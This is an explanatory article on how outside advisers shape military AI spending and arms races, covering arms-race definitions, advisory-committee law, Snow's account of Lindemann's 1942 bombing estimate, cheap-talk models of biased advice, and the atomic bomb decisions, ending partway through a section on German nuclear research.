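# How advisers influence military AI programmes and arms races

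## What is a military AI arms race, and who advises governments on it?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, weapons, cyber operations or administration. Governments that buy it have to decide how much to spend, how fast to field it and how much testing to require first. They rely partly on advice from people outside the chain of command, including members of boards and commissions, think-tank analysts, scientists, and executives of the companies that sell the systems. Much of this advice starts from a claim about a rival (in the United States, usually China), and much of it includes the phrase "arms race". Scholars of international relations define that phrase fairly strictly, and it is unclear whether competition in military AI fits the definition.

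### What military AI covers

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI broadly, as any AI system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. This includes a chatbot that drafts memos as well as a drone that picks its own targets.

The Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from the software company Palantir, is near the lethal end. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the platform now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition models outline possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another tool then proposes which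 weapon to send against which target. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax published as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that one senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Another, the chief digital and AI officer Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both men were promoting a system that their own department had bought, and a count of targets struck does not show how many were the right ones. The user numbers are also uncertain, since Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 "active users" in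 March.

GenAI.mil is a portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial language models. It passed 1.3 million users within months of its launch in late 2025, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*. Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley* names Google, OpenAI and xAI as suppliers. On autonomous weapons, Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that both sides in the Russia–Ukraine war deploy drones able to identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

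### Arms races, modernisation and commercial competition

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons faster than they otherwise would, each in response to what it believes the other is doing. Two parts of this definition are hard to check. Nobody can observe what each side would have built without the other, and the build-up depends on beliefs about the rival that someone has to supply and that may be wrong.

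Political scientists have tried to define arms races in measurable terms. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition: "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry itself rather than domestic causes, and the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities and shape their defence policies around each other. Wallace took 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as the historical norm for growth in military spending. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. The standard cases are the Anglo-German naval competition before the First World War and the US–Soviet nuclear competition.

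An army that replaces old equipment or gives its intelligence staff AI tools is modernising, which doesn't by itself amount to an arms race. On Wallace's test, this is true even if the army has a particular rival in mind, as long as its spending grows at the usual pace.

Scharre concluded in 2021 that military AI did not meet the test for an arms race. He used a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for US defence research and development on AI in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Tom's Hardware reports that the fiscal 2026 budget has a separate line for AI and autonomy for the first time, at $13.4 billion, or about 1.3% of the $1.01 trillion total. The increase from $5 billion to $13.4 billion implies growth of roughly 18% a year, well inside Wallace's arms-race range.

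But the comparison is poor. Wallace's rates apply to a country's whole military budget, and of the newer sum, $9.4 billion goes on unmanned aircraft and only $1.2 billion on supporting AI software. The whole US military budget did rise by 13% in fiscal 2026, although Wallace's rates are adjusted for inflation and headline budget figures seldom are. Even so, one year's jump in one country does little to establish an arms race, because the definition also requires the rival's spending to jump and the rivalry to be the cause. Scharre has kept to his view. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever armed forces manage to absorb the technology.

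Defence spending is a better test for a race in battleships than for one in military AI. Software costs little to copy, and private firms pay for most AI research, so a real AI arms race might barely show up in a defence budget. Scharre allows that AI systems are much harder to count than ships or missiles. He also accepts a looser sense of "arms race", borrowed from biology, for a contest in speed between armed forces that leaves neither side ahead.

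Companies compete in AI too, and politicians often treat that competition as part of the same "race". *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, separates the two because firms want profit, the leading ones are not building weapons, and revenue and market share show which firms are ahead. But commercial and military AI overlap more than this suggests. The models on GenAI.mil are commercial products, the Reuters report notes that Maven has used Anthropic's Claude model, and Fujimoto and Benz list several partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies. Still, evidence of a lead in chatbot sales does not establish a lead in weapons.

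People also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether a lead in AI lasts. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson grant that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, and that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting advantage, though they doubt it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth takes the other side. He has written that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins", and he judges the risk of moving too slowly to be worse than the risk of AI that does not quite do what people intend. His position is at least coherent if leads last, but a government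 that skips testing gains very little if its lead disappears in four months.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to defend itself make another state feel less safe, so that it arms too. This can happen even when neither state is aggressive. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that many of the means by which a state increases its security decrease the security of others.

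An arms race in automation can begin when one state lets software handle part of its air defence so that it can react faster. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the software will be used only for defence, and its own officers now seem slow by comparison, so it automates too. The first state has then lost its advantage and has reason to automate further, and a single purchase has become a competition. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, described this pressure when he asked how the United States should respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster, "even if they're bad". The two states could end up with the same balance of power as before and less human control over their weapons.

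Arming is not always a mistake in such a situation. Charles Glaser, whose work Scharre draws on, points out that making a rival less secure can deter it, and that competition is sometimes rational even when the rival will respond. In other circumstances, restraint or an arms control agreement serves a state better. The right choice depends on what the rival has and what it wants, and a government can seldom observe either directly, so it asks advisers.

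### Who gives the advice

Standing boards are the most formal source of advice. The Pentagon's Defense Policy Board has given the defence secretary strategic advice since 1985, and its 2026 members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a retired admiral and a former senator (sUAS News, *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board*, 2026). The Air Force has had a Scientific Advisory Board since 1944, with members from universities and industry (Smith, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*, 2026). In 2026 the Pentagon merged two other boards into one. The new board is meant to speed up the delivery of new capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Form New Innovation Board*, so it is unlikely to advise slowing down.

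A temporary commission is given a question to answer and an end date. In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission was already part of the public debate by 2019, when *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) mentioned it alongside Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate who had warned of "losing the AI arms race to China".

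Think tanks publish research that officials are free to ignore. For example, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers on how competition between the US and China over AI with roughly the range of human abilities might affect the risk of war.

Some scientists can advise a leader directly by letter, without going through an institution. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard urged the United States towards an atomic bomb because they feared Germany was building one. Others advise in groups, such as JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. Expert advice can also slow a military programme. In 2017 JASON reported to the Pentagon that deep neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, were "immature" in reliability and hard to validate, and that this could block their military use.

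Company executives also advise governments, sometimes in public. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, pressed Congress in 2024 to spend more on Maven. He told the House Armed Services Committee that the system had tens of thousands of users, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax. He knew the system well and his company stood to receive the money, both of which affect how much weight his testimony deserves.

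Some people move from industry into government. Emil Michael, a former executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, is now the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He established the merged board that advises the department on innovation, as Edwards (2026) reported in *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members*.

### Advising, deciding and the law between them

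Advisers make recommendations, but an official or a legislature decides and answers for the result. For example, Sankar asked Congress for Maven funds in 2024, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "programme of record", which gives it a protected line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. By then US forces were using Maven in a war, which may have been reason enough for the order, so the sequence doesn't show that Sankar's request led to it.

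American law requires this division. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, advisory committees must be "advisory only", and the responsible official decides every matter they consider. Congress passed the act after a House committee found that advisory committees had multiplied without any common policy. There were 1,021 of them in fiscal 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service guide, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

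The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) generally applies to any group that the president or an agency sets up or manages to get advice, provided at least one member is not a regular federal employee. The committee must file a charter stating its task. According to the General Services Administration (GSA), which administers the act, the charter lapses after two years unless the agency justifies a renewal or another law sets a different term. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. The committee must keep detailed minutes and, under the U.S. Code, hold its meetings in public. GSA's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* adds that it must announce them 15 days ahead.

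The exceptions are broad, and several of them fall where military advice is most sensitive:

- The act does not apply to committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency. The U.S. Code also lets the Director of National Intelligence exempt committees on national security grounds, and Congress can exempt any committee in the law that creates it.
- An agency head can close all or part of a meeting, for example to discuss classified or proprietary information. The U.S. Code (2022) requires a written decision with reasons.
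- Government rules exempt a subcommittee that reports to its parent committee and not directly to an official, even though the act's own definition of a committee includes subcommittees.
- People whom an agency brings together to give their individual views, and not a collective recommendation, fall outside the act.

Conflict-of-interest rules depend on how the agency classifies each member. "Special government employees" serve for up to 130 days a year. They must file financial disclosures and are supposed to use their own judgement on the government's behalf, but they may generally keep their outside jobs and income. "Representatives" speak for an industry or another group. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest, since representatives are expected to be partial.

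FACA therefore covers many boards and commissions but very little else. It doesn't cover executives who testify to Congress or think tanks that publish advice the government didn't request. It also doesn't cover a scientist or investor who can call the president directly, because the law applies to committees, not individuals.

### From a claim to a rival's response

Advice can feed an arms race only through a series of steps. First, someone claims that a rival has a capability or soon will. An adviser then uses the claim to recommend spending more, testing less, starting now or waiting. An official or a legislature accepts, trims or rejects the recommendation. If accepted, it becomes a programme with a budget, staff and usually a supplier, and the staff and supplier then have reasons to keep it going. Finally, the rival learns of the programme and may respond.

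The sequence can break at any point. The official may have made up his mind before the adviser spoke, and the rival may have been arming for its own reasons. The original claim may also be false, as it was in the late 1950s, when American experts believed the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly suits a state's real situation, and suggests that AI makes this error more likely. Software is harder to inspect than a missile, and the AI expert Missy Cummings has warned that a country could fairly easily fake an advance and lead others to pursue a capability that nobody has.

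A false claim that an arms race is under way can also become true. Arbel and Tokson argue that when one government invests because it believes it is in a race, the other sees the investment as hostile and invests too. The next adviser who warns of a race can then cite real spending.

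## How can a few advisers shape a government's decision?

Advisers have no vote, so they must influence a decision through what the deciding official reads, hears and signs. A few advisers can achieve a lot this way because the official seldom has the time or knowledge to redo their work.

### The main routes to influence

An adviser can shape much of a decision by choosing the question to be answered. Members of the Pentagon's merged innovation board, for example, must advise on how to deliver new capabilities faster, but they don't have to consider whether a given capability is worth having.

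Choosing which options a minister sees has a similar effect. Suppose a paper offers a crash programme, a slightly smaller one or nothing. Most ministers will pick one of the two programmes, and nobody will discuss a two-year trial. A rival adviser may be able to cancel this advantage. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) describes a result by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel, who modelled a legislature that hears from two expert committees with opposing biases. Letting the committees restrict the alternatives did not change what the legislature decided, but this result depends on there being a second committee.

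Officials depend on advisers most for technical estimates. A minister can judge whether a programme is worth the money, but cannot easily tell whether a ton of bombs will demolish thirty houses or three. If only one adviser supplies the figure, everyone else ends up arguing about what to do with it rather than whether it is right.

Personal access lets an adviser answer objections after the people who raised them have left the room. It also makes it easier to draft a leader's instructions. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser in the Second World War, often included with his personal minutes a draft for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned, according to the catalogue *LINDEMANN, Ferderick Alexander Vol2*, from the Centre for Scientific Archives. The minister then received Lindemann's words as an instruction from the prime minister. Advisers can do something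 similar for a legislature by drafting laws. The NSCAI printed draft legislative language in its final report, which saved congressional staff the work of writing it.

Finally, an adviser can take office and act on their own advice, as Emil Michael did when he moved from industry to the Pentagon. Lindemann also did this when he joined the government as paymaster general in 1942.

### Snow's three kinds of closed politics

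The British novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow built a theory of scientific advice around Lindemann. He presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1960 and published it as *Science and Government* in 1961. Snow was interested in "closed politics", in which the losing side can't appeal to a wider group such as parliament or the voters.

Snow described three kinds of politics. In committee politics, members argue in their own voices and have equal votes. In hierarchical politics, anyone who wants something done has to win over people at several levels of a chain of command, because each of them can stall. Court politics means "attempts to exert power through a man who possesses a concentration of power" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). Snow considered Lindemann's relationship with Churchill the purest example of court politics.

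Lindemann's opponent was Henry Tizard, a scientist who had gone into the civil service. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960) recounts that Tizard became head of a committee on Britain's air defence in 1934 and clashed with Lindemann the following year, after Churchill and Lindemann gained access to its secret work. Tizard wanted to concentrate on radar, while Lindemann pressed for other devices as well, including aerial mines. Two influential members resigned in protest, which Snow called "a standard English committee maneuver" in The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). Tizard won the dispute when the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

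When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, court politics gave Lindemann more power, and Tizard lost most of his influence. Snow thought Britain was lucky that this hadn't happened earlier. If Churchill had become air minister in the mid-1930s, he argued, Lindemann would have taken over Tizard's committee and stopped the radar work. Nobody can test that claim, and it attributes a great deal of influence to one adviser.

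### The bombing estimate of 1942

Snow's main example of bad advice was a short memorandum that Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent to Churchill on 30 March 1942, estimating what British bombing could do to Germany. He reckoned from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. Each new bomber would drop about 40 tons in its lifetime, and he expected about 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. Half their total load would be 200,000 tons, enough to make at least 20 million people homeless. About 22 million people lived in Germany's 58 largest towns.

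Cherwell had "little doubt" that this would break the spirit of the people, according to the text in Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*. He stated his weakest assumption, that half the bombs would land on built-up areas, but he had reason to doubt it. In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant who worked for him, had studied photographs taken during raids and found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

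In Snow's account, Tizard judged Cherwell's estimate of the destruction five times too high, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist who advised the Navy, independently judged it six times too high. The postwar bombing survey found that it had been ten times too high, according to The Harvard Crimson's report of Snow's second lecture. If all three figures are right, the critics were much closer than Cherwell but still expected nearly twice the destruction that occurred. Errors in an estimate like this multiply, so if factories deliver half the expected bombers and half the expected share of their bombs hits houses, the damage falls to a quarter. Cherwell could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without making any single absurd assumption.

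Snow concluded that Tizard and Blackett had been right and that the government had "squashed" the minority view, but several records suggest that events were more complicated.

Snow's account doesn't fit the dates, because Cherwell can't have caused a policy that was already under way when he wrote his memorandum. The Air Ministry had issued its directive for attacks on German cities in February 1942. On the night of 28 March, 234 aircraft attacked Lübeck, which the directive listed. The Canadian official history describes the raid as an attempt to demonstrate what area bombing could do. Cherwell wrote his memorandum two days after the raid.

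An Air Ministry officer compared the adviser's figures with those of Arthur Tedder, a senior air force commander, and found only slight differences, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*. The officer agreed that 250,000 tons of bombs would be enough to do decisive damage. The figure could still have been wrong, because the airmen and the adviser may have shared the same optimistic assumptions about accuracy.

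Tizard also opposed the policy less flatly than Snow's version suggests. He told Cherwell that it could not be decisive before mid-1943 (*Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, Zuckerman Archive). According to the archive's summary of a letter he wrote the same day to Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, he accepted the bombing policy but said that it could succeed only on a much larger scale (*Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard*). He may have been tactful because Sinclair was the minister responsible, but his quarrel with Cherwell seems to have been more about numbers and timing than about whether to bomb Germany.

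Sinclair and Charles Portal, the head of the air force, welcomed Cherwell's memorandum because it gave them an argument from Churchill's own scientist against others in the high command who wanted to move Bomber Command's resources elsewhere. Cherwell probably did more to protect the bombing policy than to create it, so he still had influence, but less than Snow claimed.

Snow's book set off a public argument about the two men. R. V. Jones, a physicist who had studied under Lindemann, wrote a series of newspaper articles about the dispute, which survive in the Zuckerman Archive's *Correspondence with and concerning C.P. Snow*. The Spectator (1962) complained that the gossip had distracted readers from Snow's general question of whether any government should have a single supreme scientific adviser. The question still matters despite the corrections to his history, because a prime minister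 who hears only one scientist cannot easily find out that the scientist is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Epistemic communities

Advisers can also be influential because many of them agree. The political scientist Peter Haas set out this idea in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. He defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards for judging evidence, and they work on a common policy project.

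Haas thought such groups matter most when leaders are uncertain. A government that faces an unfamiliar problem doesn't know what its interests require, so it asks people who seem to understand the problem. They explain it in their own terms, some take jobs in the bureaucracy, and their view becomes the normal one there. Colleagues in other countries may persuade their governments of the same thing. In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler traced nuclear arms control partly to a community of American strategists and scientists, so the process can support restraint.

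An epistemic community differs from a lobby because its members share standards of evidence. Haas expected them to withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby would look for another argument. This test is hard for advisers on military AI to meet because, although they can check how well a model recognises tanks in photographs, they have no agreed way to check whether a two-year lead in AI would decide a war.

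Showing that an expert community changed a decision is also difficult, because leaders choose which experts to consult and may choose those who already agree with them. The bombing dispute has this problem too, since Cherwell's calculations supported what the people who used them already wanted to do.

### How much can a biased adviser convey?

A government may know that its adviser wants a bigger programme than it does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of how much the government can still learn from him, which can be worked through with simple numbers.

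Suppose an adviser knows how large a military programme a rival's real strength justifies, and the government doesn't. The justified size is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants a programme of that size, while the adviser wants one that is 0.1 larger. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the programme chosen and the one it wants. Sending a message doesn't itself add to the adviser's loss, and the government can't check whether the message is true. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk".

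The adviser can't credibly report the exact number. If the government believed him, he would say 0.5 whenever the truth was 0.4. If the government expected this and subtracted 0.1, he would say 0.6 instead, and soon the government could learn nothing from his numbers.

He can still credibly say "small" or "large". Suppose he says "small" when the truth is below some cut-off *x* and "large" when it is above. On hearing "small", the government knows only that the truth lies between 0 and *x*, so it picks the middle, *x*/2. On hearing "large", it picks (1 + *x*)/2. For the adviser to stick to this rule, he must be indifferent between the two responses when the truth is exactly *x*. What he wants at that point is *x* + 0.1, and this has to lie halfway between them:

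*x* + 0.1 = (2*x* + 1)/4, which gives *x* = 0.3.

The government therefore responds to "small" with 0.15 and to "large" with 0.65. When the truth is 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. If the truth is 0.25, he wants 0.35 and is better off truthfully saying "small". If it is 0.35, he wants 0.45 and is better off truthfully saying "large".

The message "small" narrows the truth down to a band 0.3 wide, and "large" to a band 0.7 wide, so an adviser who likes big programmes is more informative when he calls for a small one. Wolitzky (2024) derives the general rule in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides, where each band is wider than the one below by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, there is no room for a third band. The cut-off between the two messages is 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it reaches zero when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or above, the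 adviser can convey nothing credible, and the government might as well choose 0.5 without asking him.

The adviser's bias in this example leaves the average size of the programme unchanged. The government chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average true value. But the bias makes the government's choices less precise. Their average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the government heard nothing and zero if it knew the truth. This imprecision hurts the adviser too, and he would be better off if he could commit to being honest.

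A government could also let the adviser make the decision. He would choose a programme 0.1 too large every time, for a squared error of 0.01. That is a third of the squared error when the government listens to him and decides for itself. This gives a government a legitimate reason to appoint a biased expert to office, but only if the bias is mild.

Crawford and Sobel's result has held up, although *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired part of the proof. The model has more than one solution. In one, the government ignores all advice, so the adviser has no reason to make his messages informative, and the government is right to ignore them. The figures above describe the most informative solution with a bias of 0.1, and a real government and adviser might do worse.

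### When the government does not know the bias

Governments often can't tell whether an adviser has a stake. Suppose the government thinks the adviser is equally likely to have a bias of 0.1 or none. If the adviser again has only two messages, the same method gives a cut-off of about 0.35 for a biased adviser and 0.45 for an unbiased one. The government responds to "small" with about 0.20 and to "large" with about 0.70.

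The unbiased adviser is now worse off. If the government trusted her, she could report that the truth is 0.9 and get a programme of 0.9, but here she gets 0.70. The biased adviser now pushes the programme up to an average of about 0.525, compared with about 0.475 under the unbiased one. The government is right on average across the two, but it trusts the biased adviser too much and the unbiased one too little.

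Morgan and Stocken (2003) studied this problem for financial analysts in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*. If investors have any doubt about an analyst's incentives, they cannot learn everything she knows. Under certain conditions, an analyst with no conflict of interest can credibly give bad news about a share but never good news, because a conflicted analyst would praise the share too. In defence, the equivalent of good news is news that a rival is strong. An honest expert can persuade the government that the rival is weak, but if the rival is strong, her warning sounds the same as one from someone with a weapon to sell.

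In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (2017), Chung and Harbaugh tested a simpler version on people. Biased recommendations still had some effect because decision makers only partly discounted them. When decision makers were unsure whether the expert was biased, biased experts lied more, and unbiased experts shifted their recommendations away from the suspected bias to avoid looking biased.

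Experiments give mixed support for making advisers disclose their interests, and even in theory disclosure can backfire. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found many cases in which both adviser and decision-maker do better if the adviser's bias stays hidden, because the more biased adviser can then communicate more precisely.

### Adding a second adviser

Whether a second opinion helps depends on who gives it. Krishna and Morgan modelled two advisers who both know the truth, where the second speaks after hearing the first.

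In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, both advisers want more than the government does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. If the government consults only the milder adviser, its average squared error is 0.0083. If it relies on both, the lowest error it can achieve is 0.0247, about three times as large, because the milder adviser can exaggerate a little and expect the other to back him up. Krishna and Morgan prove that adding a more biased adviser on the same side never helps, so a government advised by a panel of hawks does no better than if it consulted only the most moderate of them.

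Advisers with opposite biases can do far better. For example, a dove who wants 0.1 less than the government might speak first, followed by a hawk who wants 0.1 more. The government follows the hawk if the hawk asks for at least 0.2 more than the dove did, and otherwise follows the dove.

Suppose the truth is 0.5, the dove would like 0.4 and the hawk would like 0.6. If the dove reports 0.5, the hawk could object and ask for 0.7, but that is just as far from 0.6, so he has nothing to gain and agrees. If the dove understates it as 0.45, the hawk can ask for 0.65, which is much closer to 0.6. The government then picks 0.65, which is worse for the dove than 0.5, so the dove does best to tell the truth.

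This works whenever the truth is below 0.8. Above that, the hawk would have to threaten a programme larger than 1, which doesn't exist, so the government learns only that the truth is between 0.8 and 1 and chooses 0.9. The government's average squared error falls to about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when it hears only from the hawk. Even a hawk with a bias of 0.3, who could convey nothing credible on his own, would make the dove honest whenever the truth is below 0.4.

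No choice of two advisers lets the government learn the truth in every case. If both are extremists, with biases of 0.5 or more, it learns nothing. It also learns nothing from two opposed advisers with biases between 0.25 and 0.5 if they speak at the same time, as they do in Gilligan and Krehbiel's version. To learn from such a pair, the government needs the hawk to hear the dove's number and have a chance to answer it. A confidant avoids such a reply by seeing the leader alone.

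### What the model leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser knows the truth and shades it. Real advisers are often sincere but wrong, as Cherwell may have been, and discounting their advice for bias doesn't correct an honest mistake about where bombs land. Experiments also suggest that people dislike lying, and Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models an adviser who is worse off for lying. Other advisers care mainly about their reputation for being right. Krishna and Morgan mention work by Ottaviani and Sorensen in which such advisers ignore what they know and repeat what earlier speakers said.

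A single scale from 0 to 1 is a simplification that makes advice look less useful than it is. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer shouldn't believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, a supplier offering two drones can credibly tell an army which one suits it better, but not whether it needs a drone.

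The government in the model is also unusually capable. It knows how likely each threat is before anyone speaks, can choose any size of programme, and draws the right conclusion from every message. An adviser could not influence such a government by setting the question or drafting the options. Unlike Sinclair and Portal, it also has no favoured programme to defend.

Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out the rival, which is its most serious omission when applied to an arms race. The model assumes that the government's decision does not change the facts, so it cannot represent a false warning that comes true because the government acts on it and the rival responds.

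## What did advisers do in the atomic and hydrogen bomb decisions?

Between 1939 and 1950, scientists advised the US government on two new weapons. They first pressed a hesitant president to start work on the atomic bomb. Ten years later, the government's official scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and another president overruled them. Both arguments depended on what a rival country was doing, which the advisers knew very little about.

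### The letter of 1939

German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that may split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, worked with Albert Einstein on a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was cautious about the prospects for a bomb and did not ask for a weapons programme. In the text printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, he considered a chain reaction almost certain in the near future but a bomb "much less certain", and perhaps too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted to stay in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore and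 find money for experiments, from private donors if necessary.

Einstein noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American uranium experiments. Either a bomb project or ordinary research would explain both facts.

Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, took the letter to him in person on 11 October. According to an official Department of Energy history, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about funds, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt then set up a Uranium Committee and gave the physicists $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Sachs had used his access to bring the subject to the president's attention, but the resulting programme was still small.

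### The MAUD report

Two refugee physicists in Britain made a stronger case for urgency in March 1940. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, would be enough for a bomb, which they expected to release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They admitted they did not know of anyone else having the idea, but the physics was in published journals, so German scientists could easily have reached the same result.

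Frisch and Peierls argued that Britain should start producing a bomb at once. No shelter would protect people from such a weapon, they reasoned, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so Britain would be too late if it waited until Germany had the weapon. They wanted production to begin even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb, and they doubted that it could do so without killing large numbers of civilians.

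Frisch and Peierls thought that an isotope separation plant could be too small to attract attention, so failing to find one in Germany would have been little evidence against a German bomb programme.

The British government set up a group of scientists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, to study whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but their report of July 1941 gave a design, a cost and a date, none of which Einstein's letter had included. The report described a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT (MAUD Committee, 1941). It estimated that a plant making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, or roughly $20 million at the wartime exchange rate, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

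They knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, which some kinds of reactor use, and they thought their own approach would occur to "any capable physicist". They also argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon.

The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* calls the British report the most influential study of whether an atomic bomb was feasible. It attributes the influence partly to the British scientists' standing with Roosevelt and his two main scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush had received a disappointing report from the US National Academy of Sciences only days before the British one. So Einstein's letter to Roosevelt raised the subject, but the British report did much more to move the American programme towards a weapon.

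### The decision to build

Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941, before the physicist Arthur Compton's committee had finished checking them. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but to return for permission before starting production. Compton's committee reported in November that the United States could separate enough uranium for $50–100 million. Roosevelt replied on 19 January 1942 with a short handwritten note, in which he approved the plan and told Bush to keep it in his own safe, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

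Only ten people took part, besides the president. A Top Policy Group of Bush, Conant, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, handled broad policy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, another group of seven, including Bush and Conant, directed the work. At their October meeting, Roosevelt and Bush discussed how to control the weapon after the war, but another page of the Department of Energy's history records no follow-up.

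By the end of 1942 Bush needed far more money for the atomic programme. His *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) raised the estimate for the whole programme to about $400 million and gave a good chance of production beginning by the first half of 1945. Bush wrote that Germany might be six months or a year ahead because it had started in 1939. He recommended the highest priority for the programme even though he considered German progress "substantially unknown" and any comparison "nearly pure speculation".

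Like the MAUD Committee, Bush considered what would happen after the war. He wrote that if other nations were going to build nuclear power plants that produced explosive material as a by-product, the United States had to build them too.

Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December 1942. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* describes his approval as almost inevitable after the smaller commitments of the previous year, and finds that no single decision created the project. The project cost more than $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate. Bush was much more accurate about the timing, as the first test took place in July 1945.

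### What Germany decided

Einstein was right to worry about Germany. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, and other scientists had alerted the German army to the possibility of a uranium explosive by the end of April 1939, according to The New York Review of Books. The army had a research programme by August, and by October it had requisitioned the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics.

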